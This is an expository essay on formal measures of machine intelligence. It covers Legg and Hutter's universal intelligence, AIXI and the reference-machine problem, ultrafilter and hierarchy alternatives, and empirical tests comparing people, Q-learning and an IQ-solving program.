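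*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other organisms as agents, while noting that the claim is less controversial for more highly organised ones. Its working definition allows an agent to have any goal, so it doesn't measure how well a bacterium does. A bacterium is modestly good at finding sugar but superb at leaving descendants, and if that second goal is the one measured, dividing by resources raises its score further, because it runs on a minute fraction of the energy that a dog needs. Measuring optimisation power relative to resources can therefore repeat the mistake of counting offspring. Requiring success across many domains helps, since a bacterium can pursue few goals besides its own survival and reproduction, but only if the list includes enough domains in which bacteria can't succeed.

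Natural selection is harder to dismiss because it also has breadth. It has produced wings, eyes and immune systems, which are enormously improbable by almost any measure. In *Intelligence*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky tells an imaginary critic that intelligence usually means the ability to solve hard problems. The critic points out that coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids. Minsky replies that no coral animal solves the problem of building a reef, and no individual bird discovers how to fly. They use solutions that evolution found. The critic then asks whether evolution must be intelligent. Minsky says no, because people also use "intelligent" to emphasise "swiftness and efficiency", and evolution is too slow.

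Slowness alone is a poor reason to call a process unintelligent. If a mathematician took a million years over each thought but never made a mistake, we would call the mathematician slow but probably still intelligent. Inefficiency is a better reason, and we can measure efficiency without reference to human lifetimes. A process that makes a billion random attempts and keeps the best can expect about 30 bits of optimisation power (log₂ of a billion) without any understanding of the task. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't include the number of attempts, as one of his readers complained. If we count attempts as a resource, natural selection looks much less impressive, because it relies on trying variations in vast numbers of organisms, and most of the harmful variations die out.

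Ng takes the opposite view and treats a species as expressing intelligence over many generations. Someone who accepts this can say that Minsky has shown only that natural selection is inefficient, which doesn't stop it from being intelligent. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a distinction between optimisers and agents that might settle the matter. An optimiser only moves things up an order of preference. An agent also has to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a fairly good result and a 60% chance of a very good one, so it needs some way to represent how much better one result is than another. Natural selection produces variants, some of which die, but it doesn't choose between gambles.

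Natural selection gives a mixed result on the earlier test of whether a surprising classification leads to further truths. Calling it an optimiser leads us to expect that unrelated animals living in similar conditions will evolve similar bodies, as sharks and dolphins do, and that bacteria exposed to a drug will tend to become resistant. These predictions are correct and useful. Calling it intelligent would also lead us to expect foresight, such as accepting a worse design for a few generations to reach a much better one. Natural selection cannot plan this, though chance may sometimes carry a population through the worse stage. The word "intelligent" therefore adds a false prediction, which is a reason to agree with Minsky about evolution, even though his reason was that it is slow.

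## Averaging performance over all environments

Legg and Hutter measure breadth without choosing a list of domains. They include every environment that a computer could simulate and use a mathematical rule to set how much each one counts. They call this measure *universal intelligence*. Researchers still use it, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal, quantitative definition of machine intelligence.

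### The formula and its parts

Legg and Hutter start from their summary of the experts' definitions, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and replace each part of it with something exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over all computable environments μ.

Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent with policy π. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.

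V represents the agent's success in achieving goals. Under other goal-based definitions, it is hard to determine which goals a system has. Legg and Hutter let the environment set the goal through the reward, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but one environment may give reward for winning a game and another for solving a puzzle.

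Legg and Hutter also need a rule for adding up rewards over time. The usual method is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward i steps away by γⁱ, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. But an agent scored this way has no reason to plan more than about twenty steps ahead, and somebody has to choose γ. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V is then always between 0 and 1, and each environment determines how much late rewards count.

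The "wide range" is the set of all computable environments, those for which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. This includes games of chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because no computer could run a test in them. They add that no known physical law is uncomputable in this sense.

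There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Someone could defend 58 instead, because the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. Giving simple environments more weight likewise favours agents that expect simple patterns.

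V is an expected reward because a sensible choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" each time. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, and the people in the maze experiments who judged by strategy would presumably agree. Traps like this hardly affect Υ, because it averages over many other environments.

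### How particular agents score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method can compute K. But Legg and Hutter can sometimes argue that one agent scores higher than another. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner, which records the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best one, does better in almost every environment. The basic learner does badly in an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions, because it ignores what it did last. An agent that remembers its last two steps can learn to alternate.

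That agent in turn fails on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement makes the agent more capable and raises its score, as we would expect.

The chess program Deep Blue scores below even the basic learner because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. This fits the common opinion that a chess program is clever at one thing but not intelligent overall. The measure also correctly gives the adult no credit for having ten billion dollars, because an agent brings only its policy into an environment.

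It is much less clear where people would rank, as Legg and Hutter acknowledged, and the same is true of dogs. The formula applies to policies, so before scoring a dog we would have to decide how to present observations to it and which of its movements count as actions. These decisions could change an animal's score considerably, since Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses.

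*AIXI*, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score because it is designed to maximise the same average that Υ calculates. It starts by treating each weight 2^(−K(μ)) as the probability that it is in environment μ. It revises these probabilities as it makes observations, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because that would require computing K, but programmers can try to approximate it.

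### Why Legg and Hutter call it objective

Legg and Hutter state that universal intelligence depends on no subjective criteria and "is in no way anthropocentric". They argue that ordinary intelligence tests reflect the culture and values of the people who choose the problems, whereas the weights in their own measure come from the theory of computation. All the models of computation that mathematicians have proposed so far can compute the same things, so computation does not seem to be the product of any one culture.

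Nothing in the formula refers to a human being, but K depends on the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can affect the ranking. They still give the measure full marks for being objective and unbiased when they compare it with other tests.

### A ranking that reverses

To see how the ranking can change, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A fixed policy always does the same thing, which is perfect in A and useless in B and C. A learner does poorly in A and well in B and C.

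| Environment | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 | Reward of fixed policy | Reward of learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, the fixed policy scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the learner scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.4875, so the fixed policy is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, with both agents behaving exactly as before, the fixed policy scores 0.125 and the learner scores 0.0375 + 0.225 + 0.45 = 0.7125, nearly six times as much.

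The complexities that the two machines assign to an environment never differ by more than 2 bits. A 2-bit difference multiplies or divides the environment's weight by 4, though it would be negligible for most purposes. In general, if the complexities never differ by more than c bits, switching machines multiplies or divides any agent's score by at most 2ᶜ. An agent is certain to keep its lead over another only if its score is more than 2²ᶜ times the other's, which is 16 times when c is 2.

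Leads that large are hard to achieve. One computable environment gives every agent the full reward, whatever the agent does. If that environment's complexity is 10 bits, every agent scores at least 1/1,024 and at most 1, so no agent's score can be more than 1,024 times another's. In that case, once c reaches 5, no agent can lead another by enough for the guarantee to apply.

### The dogmatic prior

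For many years it was unclear how bad these reversals could be. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the reversals can be almost as bad as possible. Their proof uses *priors*, the weights that an agent or a measure gives to environments before any observations. A *universal* prior gives every computable environment a positive weight.

Choose any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, such as always doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments, weighted by complexity. Now imagine an environment ν that behaves just as ξ does while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this "going to hell". They combine the two as

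ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is a universal prior too, and some universal machine produces it. Leike and Hutter call it the *dogmatic prior*, because it makes an agent obey the chosen policy like a dogma.

Suppose we build AIXI with this prior and set ε to 0.01. Measure future reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can count against ν. Its share of AIXI's belief stays at 1/(1 + ε), about 99%.
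2. If AIXI keeps following the policy, it can expect the same reward from ν as from ξ.
3. If AIXI departs from the policy, it gets 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ. Its expected reward is then at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01.
4. So whenever following the policy promises more than 0.01, the policy's next action is the only optimal one.

An AIXI with this prior will therefore do nothing for as long as the expected reward from doing nothing is more than a hundredth of the maximum. By choosing a prior with a lower threshold, we can make it do nothing for as many steps as we like. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so beyond some point the remaining steps hardly affect the score.

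Any computable policy can therefore score near the maximum. AIXI has the highest possible score on the machine that matches its prior. The do-nothing policy acts as AIXI does at every step that significantly affects the score, so it scores almost as high. The same argument applies to a thermostat's policy, which would then score at least about as high as an adult's.

There are two ways to make AIXI score near the minimum. One is to build it with a dogmatic prior that enforces a terrible policy and then measure it on an ordinary machine. If a task rewards each correctly predicted bit, the prior can enforce a policy that gets only every third bit right, so AIXI does worse than random guessing. The other way is to keep AIXI the same and change the measure. If 99% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to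 full reward forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Leike and Hutter's slightly weaker general result is that the choice of machine can make any computable policy *nearly* optimal. They get full optimality if the agent considers only a fixed number of steps. For that case, they describe a machine that scrambles the agent's early actions with every possible string of bits, giving each string equal weight. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal.

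"Subjective" here means relative to a reference machine, not based on someone's opinion about intelligence. If we chose that machine by drawing lots, the scores would be arbitrary but wouldn't depend on human judgement.

### Why prediction is safer than action

The same mathematics works better for prediction. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting sequences by weighting every computable explanation by its simplicity. Leike and Hutter note that if a program generates the sequence, changing the reference machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends this to predictors that only approximate Solomonoff's, and changing the machine alters only the constants in their guarantee. Those constants can be large. If the machines differ by c bits, part of the predictor's error may grow by a factor of about 4ᶜ, which is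 over a million when c is 10.

A bad prior is less dangerous in prediction, because a predictor sees the next item whatever it predicted, and this corrects the prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The dogmatic AIXI never departs from its policy, so it never discovers that the threatened punishment is imaginary.

This suggests making the agent explore more, as does BayesExp, an agent that Leike and Hutter discuss. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whichever machine is used to build it. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may fall into a trap where even the best possible performance is poor. Exploring more also protects only against a bad prior in the agent, and the measure can still use a bad choice of machine.

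### Looking for the right machine

Leike and Hutter's theorems show what an unlucky or malicious choice of machine can do, but they don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how a dog and a thermostat rank. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they report that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. If someone could define what makes a machine natural, we could exclude the dogmatic ones.

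Markus Müller made the most ambitious attempt. He considered universal machines that keep switching to imitating one another, where a switch is more probable the shorter the program it needs. If the machines' shares settled, the machines that are easiest to imitate would have the largest shares, and we could call those simple without relying on anyone's taste. The method fails because no stable set of shares exists.

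We could fix a standard machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. The rule may also fail to exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one if its dogma is to hold while expected reward stays above 0.001. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, its program has to describe the standard machine and the dogma, and "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

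Some researchers treat the choice of machine as a convention. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes a canonical machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because it stands out. People could still write programs in whatever language they like and translate them. This proposal concerns learning from data, where the choice matters less.

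Agreeing on a reference machine by convention would let researchers reproduce each other's results. But changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas changing from miles to kilometres never changes which of two roads is longer. The convention would be more like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The choice of basket can change which of two years had higher inflation, and governments still find the figure useful. However, statisticians can defend a basket by pointing to what people buy. It is hard to see how anyone could defend a reference machine except by pointing to the sensible rankings it produces, and "sensible" would mean close to the commonsense ranking.

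We might try to avoid choosing a universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026), a philosophical paper that uses similar weights, counts only the predictions of its theory that hold on every such machine. By the same rule, one agent would be more intelligent than another only if it scored higher on every machine.

Leike and Hutter's results imply that no ranking of two agents that behave differently holds on every machine. If a brilliant agent and a stupid one would at some point behave differently, there is an earliest history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment replays that history, then gives full reward for ever for the stupid agent's choice and nothing for the other. Some machine gives that environment nearly all the weight, so the stupid agent outranks the brilliant one on that machine. The same argument applies to any two agents that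 would at some point behave differently, whichever is ranked higher to begin with.

### A machine that knows what people know

Another response is to choose a machine that suits human beings. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses large language models as reference machines for a test made of sequence puzzles. The "program" is a prompt in ordinary language. Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the prompt given the start of the sequence, so a prompt with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long. Each prompt that makes the model continue the sequence correctly is scored by adding its length to the logarithm of the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) the model processes. The difficulty of the puzzle is the lowest of these scores.

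One puzzle begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The short prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough to continue it. A minimal Turing machine has no built-in geographical information, so its program would have to spell out the whole list.

Hernández-Orallo describes this choice as "fixing the representations to human culture". The choice gives researchers a reason to prefer one kind of machine over another and lets them estimate how hard a puzzle is before any person or program has solved it. Hernández-Orallo also warns that benchmarks whose difficulty depends on human performance become circular or soon get too easy, and this scale avoids both problems.

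The measure still depends on people in another way, because the language model learned from text they wrote. Legg and Hutter's measure would depend on people in the same way if it used Wikipedia as background data. This matters little when we compare language models trained on similar text, but it would matter if we measured an octopus. Nobody has to judge what is intelligent, though, so the measure is relative to humans without being circular.

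### The weight of simple environments

Even if everyone agrees on a machine, Υ depends mostly on simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score comes almost entirely from those at or below 100. The cut-off depends on the machine, but there is always one because the weights add up to a finite total. Some finite set of environments has 99% of that total, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 1%.

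The same is true of any weighted average over infinitely many environments, so we can only choose which environments dominate. Legg and Hutter choose the simple ones to reward the use of Occam's razor. They expect a very intelligent agent to do well in simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But a rather stupid agent might also do well in the simple ones. If so, the measure could fail to distinguish a basic learning program from a dog or a person.

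Occam's razor is a disputed justification for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, questions the related claim that Solomonoff's method provides a foundation for the razor. Sterkenburg describes the usual view in statistics and machine learning, that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

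The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can produce this sequence, since the predictor is itself a program, but the predictor will never learn to predict it. So every agent that anyone could build fails in some environments, and its score depends on how much weight those environments have.

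Some critics base a more radical objection on the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem gets equal weight, and these critics conclude that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't use equal weights. This fully answers the objection, but it also means that agents differ in universal intelligence only because some environments count for more than others, so the choice of weights needs to be justified.

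### Unlimited time to think

Υ doesn't take into account how much computation an agent uses. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent that thinks for a million years before each move scores no lower for it. AIXI gets the highest score, although nobody could run it. Leike and Hutter show that a program could get as close to that score as we like just by storing what AIXI would do over enough early steps.

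Several of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected require efficiency, but the two consider this requirement either superfluous or wrong. If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person merely because its brain is smaller.

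The rat example is a good argument against dividing a score by the resources used, as MIRI's definition does, but a weaker one against comparing agents that have the same resources. If two students solve the same problems but one takes a week and the other an hour, most people would call the faster one more intelligent. Υ doesn't reflect this difference in speed unless it affects how many steps an agent needs to learn. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters, but they treat it as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation.

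*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) includes resources more directly. It starts from Legg and Hutter's sum, describes it as practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite set of tasks. It then scores a program together with the hardware that runs it. This score is measurable, but someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, which Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

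### An agent that loses on purpose

A version of AIXI that always takes the action with the *lowest* expected reward would need as much skill as AIXI, because swapping high and low rewards would turn one into the other. Yet it would have the lowest possible score. Similarly, a person who manages to lose every game of chess against a weak opponent has to understand chess, and someone watching might well notice this.

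Legg and Hutter can reply that their measure concerns the ability to achieve a given goal, and the twin is pursuing the opposite one. When they call the random agent the least intelligent, they explicitly set aside agents that are trying to do badly. This is reasonable if we are deciding which machine to use, but it means a low score can indicate either inability or a different goal. To tell which, we need to find out what the agent is trying to do, which supplying the goal through rewards was supposed to make unnecessary.

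A *symmetric* prior helps somewhat by giving each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. The random agent then scores 0.5. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original. A score far below 0.5 would therefore indicate skill in avoiding reward.

Symmetry doesn't solve the problem of the reference machine. We could still put nearly all the weight on a mirrored pair of environments in which the first action determines all the rewards. No agent could know in advance which of the two it was in, so every agent would score about 0.5.

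### Letting the environments vote

Alexander compares two agents to decide which is more intelligent, without giving either a numerical score. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. The problem is how to combine infinitely many votes into one result.

Suppose a voting rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, if there are finitely many voters and three or more candidates (here "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal"), the rule must make one voter a dictator. That would be useless for measuring intelligence, because for any single environment, some agent can ignore everything it observes and still match the highest reward by repeating the best agent's moves. But the economists Alan Kirman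 and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many voters, we can avoid a dictator by using an *ultrafilter*.

An ultrafilter decides which sets of voters win. The empty set never wins. Any set that contains a winning set also wins, and the overlap of two winning sets wins too. Given any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters wins. An ultrafilter is *free* if no single voter is a winning set. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning set.

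Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide the comparison between two agents. Simple environments therefore can't dominate the result, because only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit. The comparison is also transitive, so if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

It gives up a great deal in return, because it ranks two agents without measuring how far apart they are. Earning 10,000 more in an environment counts exactly as much as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that we could multiply all the rewards in an environment by any positive number without otherwise changing it. Both agents and environments also have to be deterministic.

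A more serious problem is that mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that it is impossible to specify one. So we can't use the definition to find out how a particular dog compares with a particular program. Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence can't be defined.

The definition allows some general theorems, including two about a team that acts as agent A when the first observation is an even number and as agent B when it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent ones makes the team more intelligent, as we would hope. But Alexander also proves that the team is always exactly as intelligent as one of its two members. This is because either the environments that start with an even number or those that start with an odd number form a winning set, and the rest have no influence. An agent could therefore perform terribly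 in half of all environments without being ranked as less intelligent.

Which half matters depends on the ultrafilter, and there are infinitely many. Any infinite set of environments counts as a majority under some free ultrafilter. So if each of two agents outperforms the other in infinitely many environments, the first ranks higher under one ultrafilter and the second ranks higher under another. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may measure different types of intelligence. Choosing an ultrafilter is still arbitrary, as Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine was, and no one can write down a free ultrafilter explicitly.

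### Climbing a hierarchy

In 2011, Bill Hibbard proposed another measure that aims to stop easy environments from counting for more than hard ones. He arranges sets of environments in order of difficulty and defines an agent's intelligence as the level of the hardest set it can pass. Doing well in easy environments therefore can't make up for failing in hard ones.

Hibbard's measure is numerical, unlike Alexander's, but coarse. Its levels rank agents but don't measure how much more intelligent one is than another, and an agent that narrowly fails a level gets no credit for coming close. The result also depends on how we build the hierarchy and what we count as a pass. Two hierarchies that put different skills at the bottom could rank the same two agents in opposite orders, as the two machines did with the fixed policy and the learner.

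## Running an objective test on people and programs

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, so Legg and Hutter left building a workable test to later researchers. Two groups each published one in 2011. One group tested only programs, and the other tested both programs and people.

### From an infinite sum to a twenty-minute test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, worked out what a finite test needs. Such a test uses a sample of environments, and many computable environments are useless in a small sample. For example, if one early mistake fixes an agent's rewards for ever, its later actions reveal nothing about it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore keep only environments that discriminate between agents and are *balanced*, meaning that an agent acting at random can expect an average score.

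The examiner also needs a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The 2011 experiment on people used an ordinary file-compression program for this. If a pattern of moves is written as 26 digits and the program shortens them to 19 characters, the pattern's complexity counts as 19.

Time is also a problem, because a fast program and a slow animal can't sensibly take a test at the same pace. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an *anytime intelligence test*, which the examiner can stop at any moment. A longer test gives a more accurate score. The test starts with very simple environments at a very fast pace. The environments become more complex if the agent does well, and the pace slows if it does badly. The score depends on how much complexity and speed the agent can cope with.

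Finally, people, animals and programs need the same task in a form that each can perceive. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, consider an interface fair if it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. This still leaves a lot of choice. They give the example of a game that can appear as a string of characters or as a coloured picture. Both contain the same information, but people would typically score much better with the picture. They suggest giving each agent the benefit of the doubt:

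U(π) = the largest value, over all settings θ, of the score that π approaches under θ as testing time increases.

Here θ covers the pace of the test and how detailed the agent's information is. An examiner can try only a few settings, so a low score may just mean that nobody has found the right one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, whom others assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

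### Twenty people against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a simplified version of the anytime test to compare university staff and doctoral students with Q-learning. The player and two figures, Good and Evil, move between cells. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat the same sequence of moves from different starting cells. The player can see the whole board but has to work out which figure is Good and where it will go next.

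Each test consisted of seven environments, with three to nine cells each. The player had 20 steps in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest and 350 altogether. The researchers estimated four seconds a move, or about 23 minutes for the whole test. The human players saw neutral symbols for Good and Evil, because a skull and crossbones would have given them information that the program didn't have. The researchers generated twenty tests and gave each one to a person and to Q-learning.

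The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time (P = 0.506). This doesn't prove that the two are equal, because the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from people being about 0.05 ahead to the program being about 0.09 ahead. But that interval makes it unlikely that people have a large advantage at this game.

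The number of cells made no significant difference to the scores, but the complexity of Good and Evil's pattern did. Its correlation with reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so both tended to earn less when the pattern was harder to compress. In this respect the test worked as the theory predicts, since people's scores were related to a measure of difficulty that was not based on human performance.

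Several features of the experiment favoured the program. Q-learning has two main settings, which control how quickly it revises its estimates and how much weight it gives to later rewards. The researchers tried 20 values of each and ran each of the 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. They therefore used four billion steps of play to choose the program's settings, while each person played 350 steps. However, people could carry lessons over from one environment to the next, because the researchers could not reset their memories.

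The researchers also simplified the game so that Good and Evil never reacted to the player, the difficulty didn't adapt, and speed didn't count. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought more complex environments and longer sessions might change the result, but not necessarily in people's favour. People found some of the hardest patterns very difficult, and Q-learning improves with long practice.

### Is it circular to reject the result?

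Insa-Cabrera and colleagues decided that the test was at fault. We can set out their reasoning like this:

1. If the test measured intelligence, a large difference in intelligence would produce a clear difference in scores.
2. People are much more intelligent than Q-learning.
3. Their scores were not clearly different.
4. So the test doesn't measure intelligence.

This argument is valid and isn't circular, because none of its premises assumes that the test is faulty. The second premise does come from the commonsense ranking, which the test was supposed to do without. But the researchers used the ranking to check the test, and human opinion played no part in the scoring.

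The test could become circular if researchers revise it in response to the results. If they kept changing it until people won, that win would not be evidence that the test was right. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the weighting by simplicity is to blame, since it favours simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction. They want more weight on environments "where intelligence can show its full potential", such as those that call for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge. There are good reasons to include these abilities regardless of who has them. But if researchers include an ability only because people are good at it, the definition depends on human judgement again. They could guard against this by fixing the new environments first and then testing agents that were not used to choose them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do suggest testing children and apes.

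The second premise also has some support that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of Q-learning. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) reports a companion experiment that included a "trivial follower", a program that steps onto Good's cell whenever it is next to it and otherwise moves at random. In an example with eight cells, the follower earned nearly 0.5 per step. Q-learning climbed slowly to about 0.625 over 10,000 steps, and an "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move earned about 0.83. The follower's simple rule therefore earned more than half as much as the oracle, which is a reason to doubt that the game requires much intelligence, regardless of how people perform on it.

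In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) found that such agents, unlike people, do much worse when researchers simplify a task the agents have trained on. These agents use neural networks and are more sophisticated than the Q-learning of 2011, so the finding bears on the 2011 result only indirectly. But it is the sort of evidence the second premise needs, because anyone can check whether a player copes with an easier version of a game without having an opinion about what intelligence is.

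Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare most existing intelligence tests with early thermometers, whose makers did not know exactly what they were measuring. Before anyone had a theory of temperature, people could tell by touch that boiling water is hotter than ice. They could legitimately, and without circularity, reject an instrument that gave the same reading for both. A test that places lecturers level with Q-learning looks faulty in the same way.

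People first checked thermometers against the sense of touch, but later used them to correct it. A stone floor feels colder than a carpet in the same room, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. We believe the thermometer because instruments made in different ways give roughly the same readings, and because the readings predict other things, such as whether water will freeze. To justify trusting an intelligence test over the commonsense ranking, researchers would have to show that different tests give roughly the same result for the same machine, or that a test's score predicts what else the machine can do.

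### A 960-line program takes IQ tests

IQ tests are the obvious comparison for the game of Good and Evil. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, wrote a program of about 960 lines that answers IQ questions typed into a web page. It uses key words to identify the type of question, then applies a routine for that type. For a number series, it checks whether the numbers increase by a fixed amount, are multiplied by a fixed amount, or follow one of a few other common rules. For questions such as "what completes the first word and starts the second: wi..nt", it searches a list of words.

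The program averaged 96.27 over twelve tests, close to the human average of 100, but its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It averaged 105.5 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 77.75 on the other four. It did best on tests that focus on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that need general knowledge or an understanding of language.

The program also had help from Sanghi and Dowe, who retyped most of the questions in a form it could read, for example changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt". It couldn't attempt picture questions, so they gave it the average score for guessing, which is a quarter of a mark for a question with four options. The program was only an undergraduate project that took a quarter of one semester.

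*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes this result as the first empirical demonstration that such tests are not valid for machines. Like the argument about Q-learning, this conclusion depends on assuming that the program isn't intelligent, but here the assumption is easy to defend because anyone can read the code. It contains only routines for a few types of question, and Sanghi and Dowe admit that the program would fail an unusual test whose questions it couldn't identify. A person with the same score would understand most of the questions on such a test.

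The two experiments also let us check whether the tests agree with each other, as thermometers do. Q-learning matched people at the game of Good and Evil, and Sanghi and Dowe's program nearly matched them on IQ tests. If both tests measured the same thing in machines as in people, each program should do fairly well on the other test. But Sanghi and Dowe's program has no routine for playing the game, and Q-learning could only guess at IQ questions, because each new question would be a situation missing from its table. The tests therefore give opposite results for both programs, and we can conclude this without first deciding how intelligent either program is.

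### Can better questions rescue the IQ test?

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the psychology journal *Intelligence*, proposed giving IQ tests to Watson, the IBM program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The challenge had two levels. At the first, programmers could see the types of test in advance. At the second they could not, and only a computer that passed this level "could be said to be truly intelligent". Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

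In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that Sanghi and Dowe had in effect taken it up eight years earlier, and that their program had passed some tests it hadn't seen before. They accepted that Detterman's colleagues could easily put together tests that the program would fail and the average person would pass. But someone would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to find new questions. They compared this to CAPTCHAs, which keep automated programs off websites by asking visitors to read distorted letters. A CAPTCHA works only while machines can't read the letters, and reading them isn't a sign of great intelligence in anyone. A test of whatever machines currently fail would likewise distinguish people from machines without measuring intelligence.

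Their warning also applies to the 2011 experiment, in which both took part. If its designers had responded to the tie by looking for environments where Q-learning fails, they would have been making a CAPTCHA.

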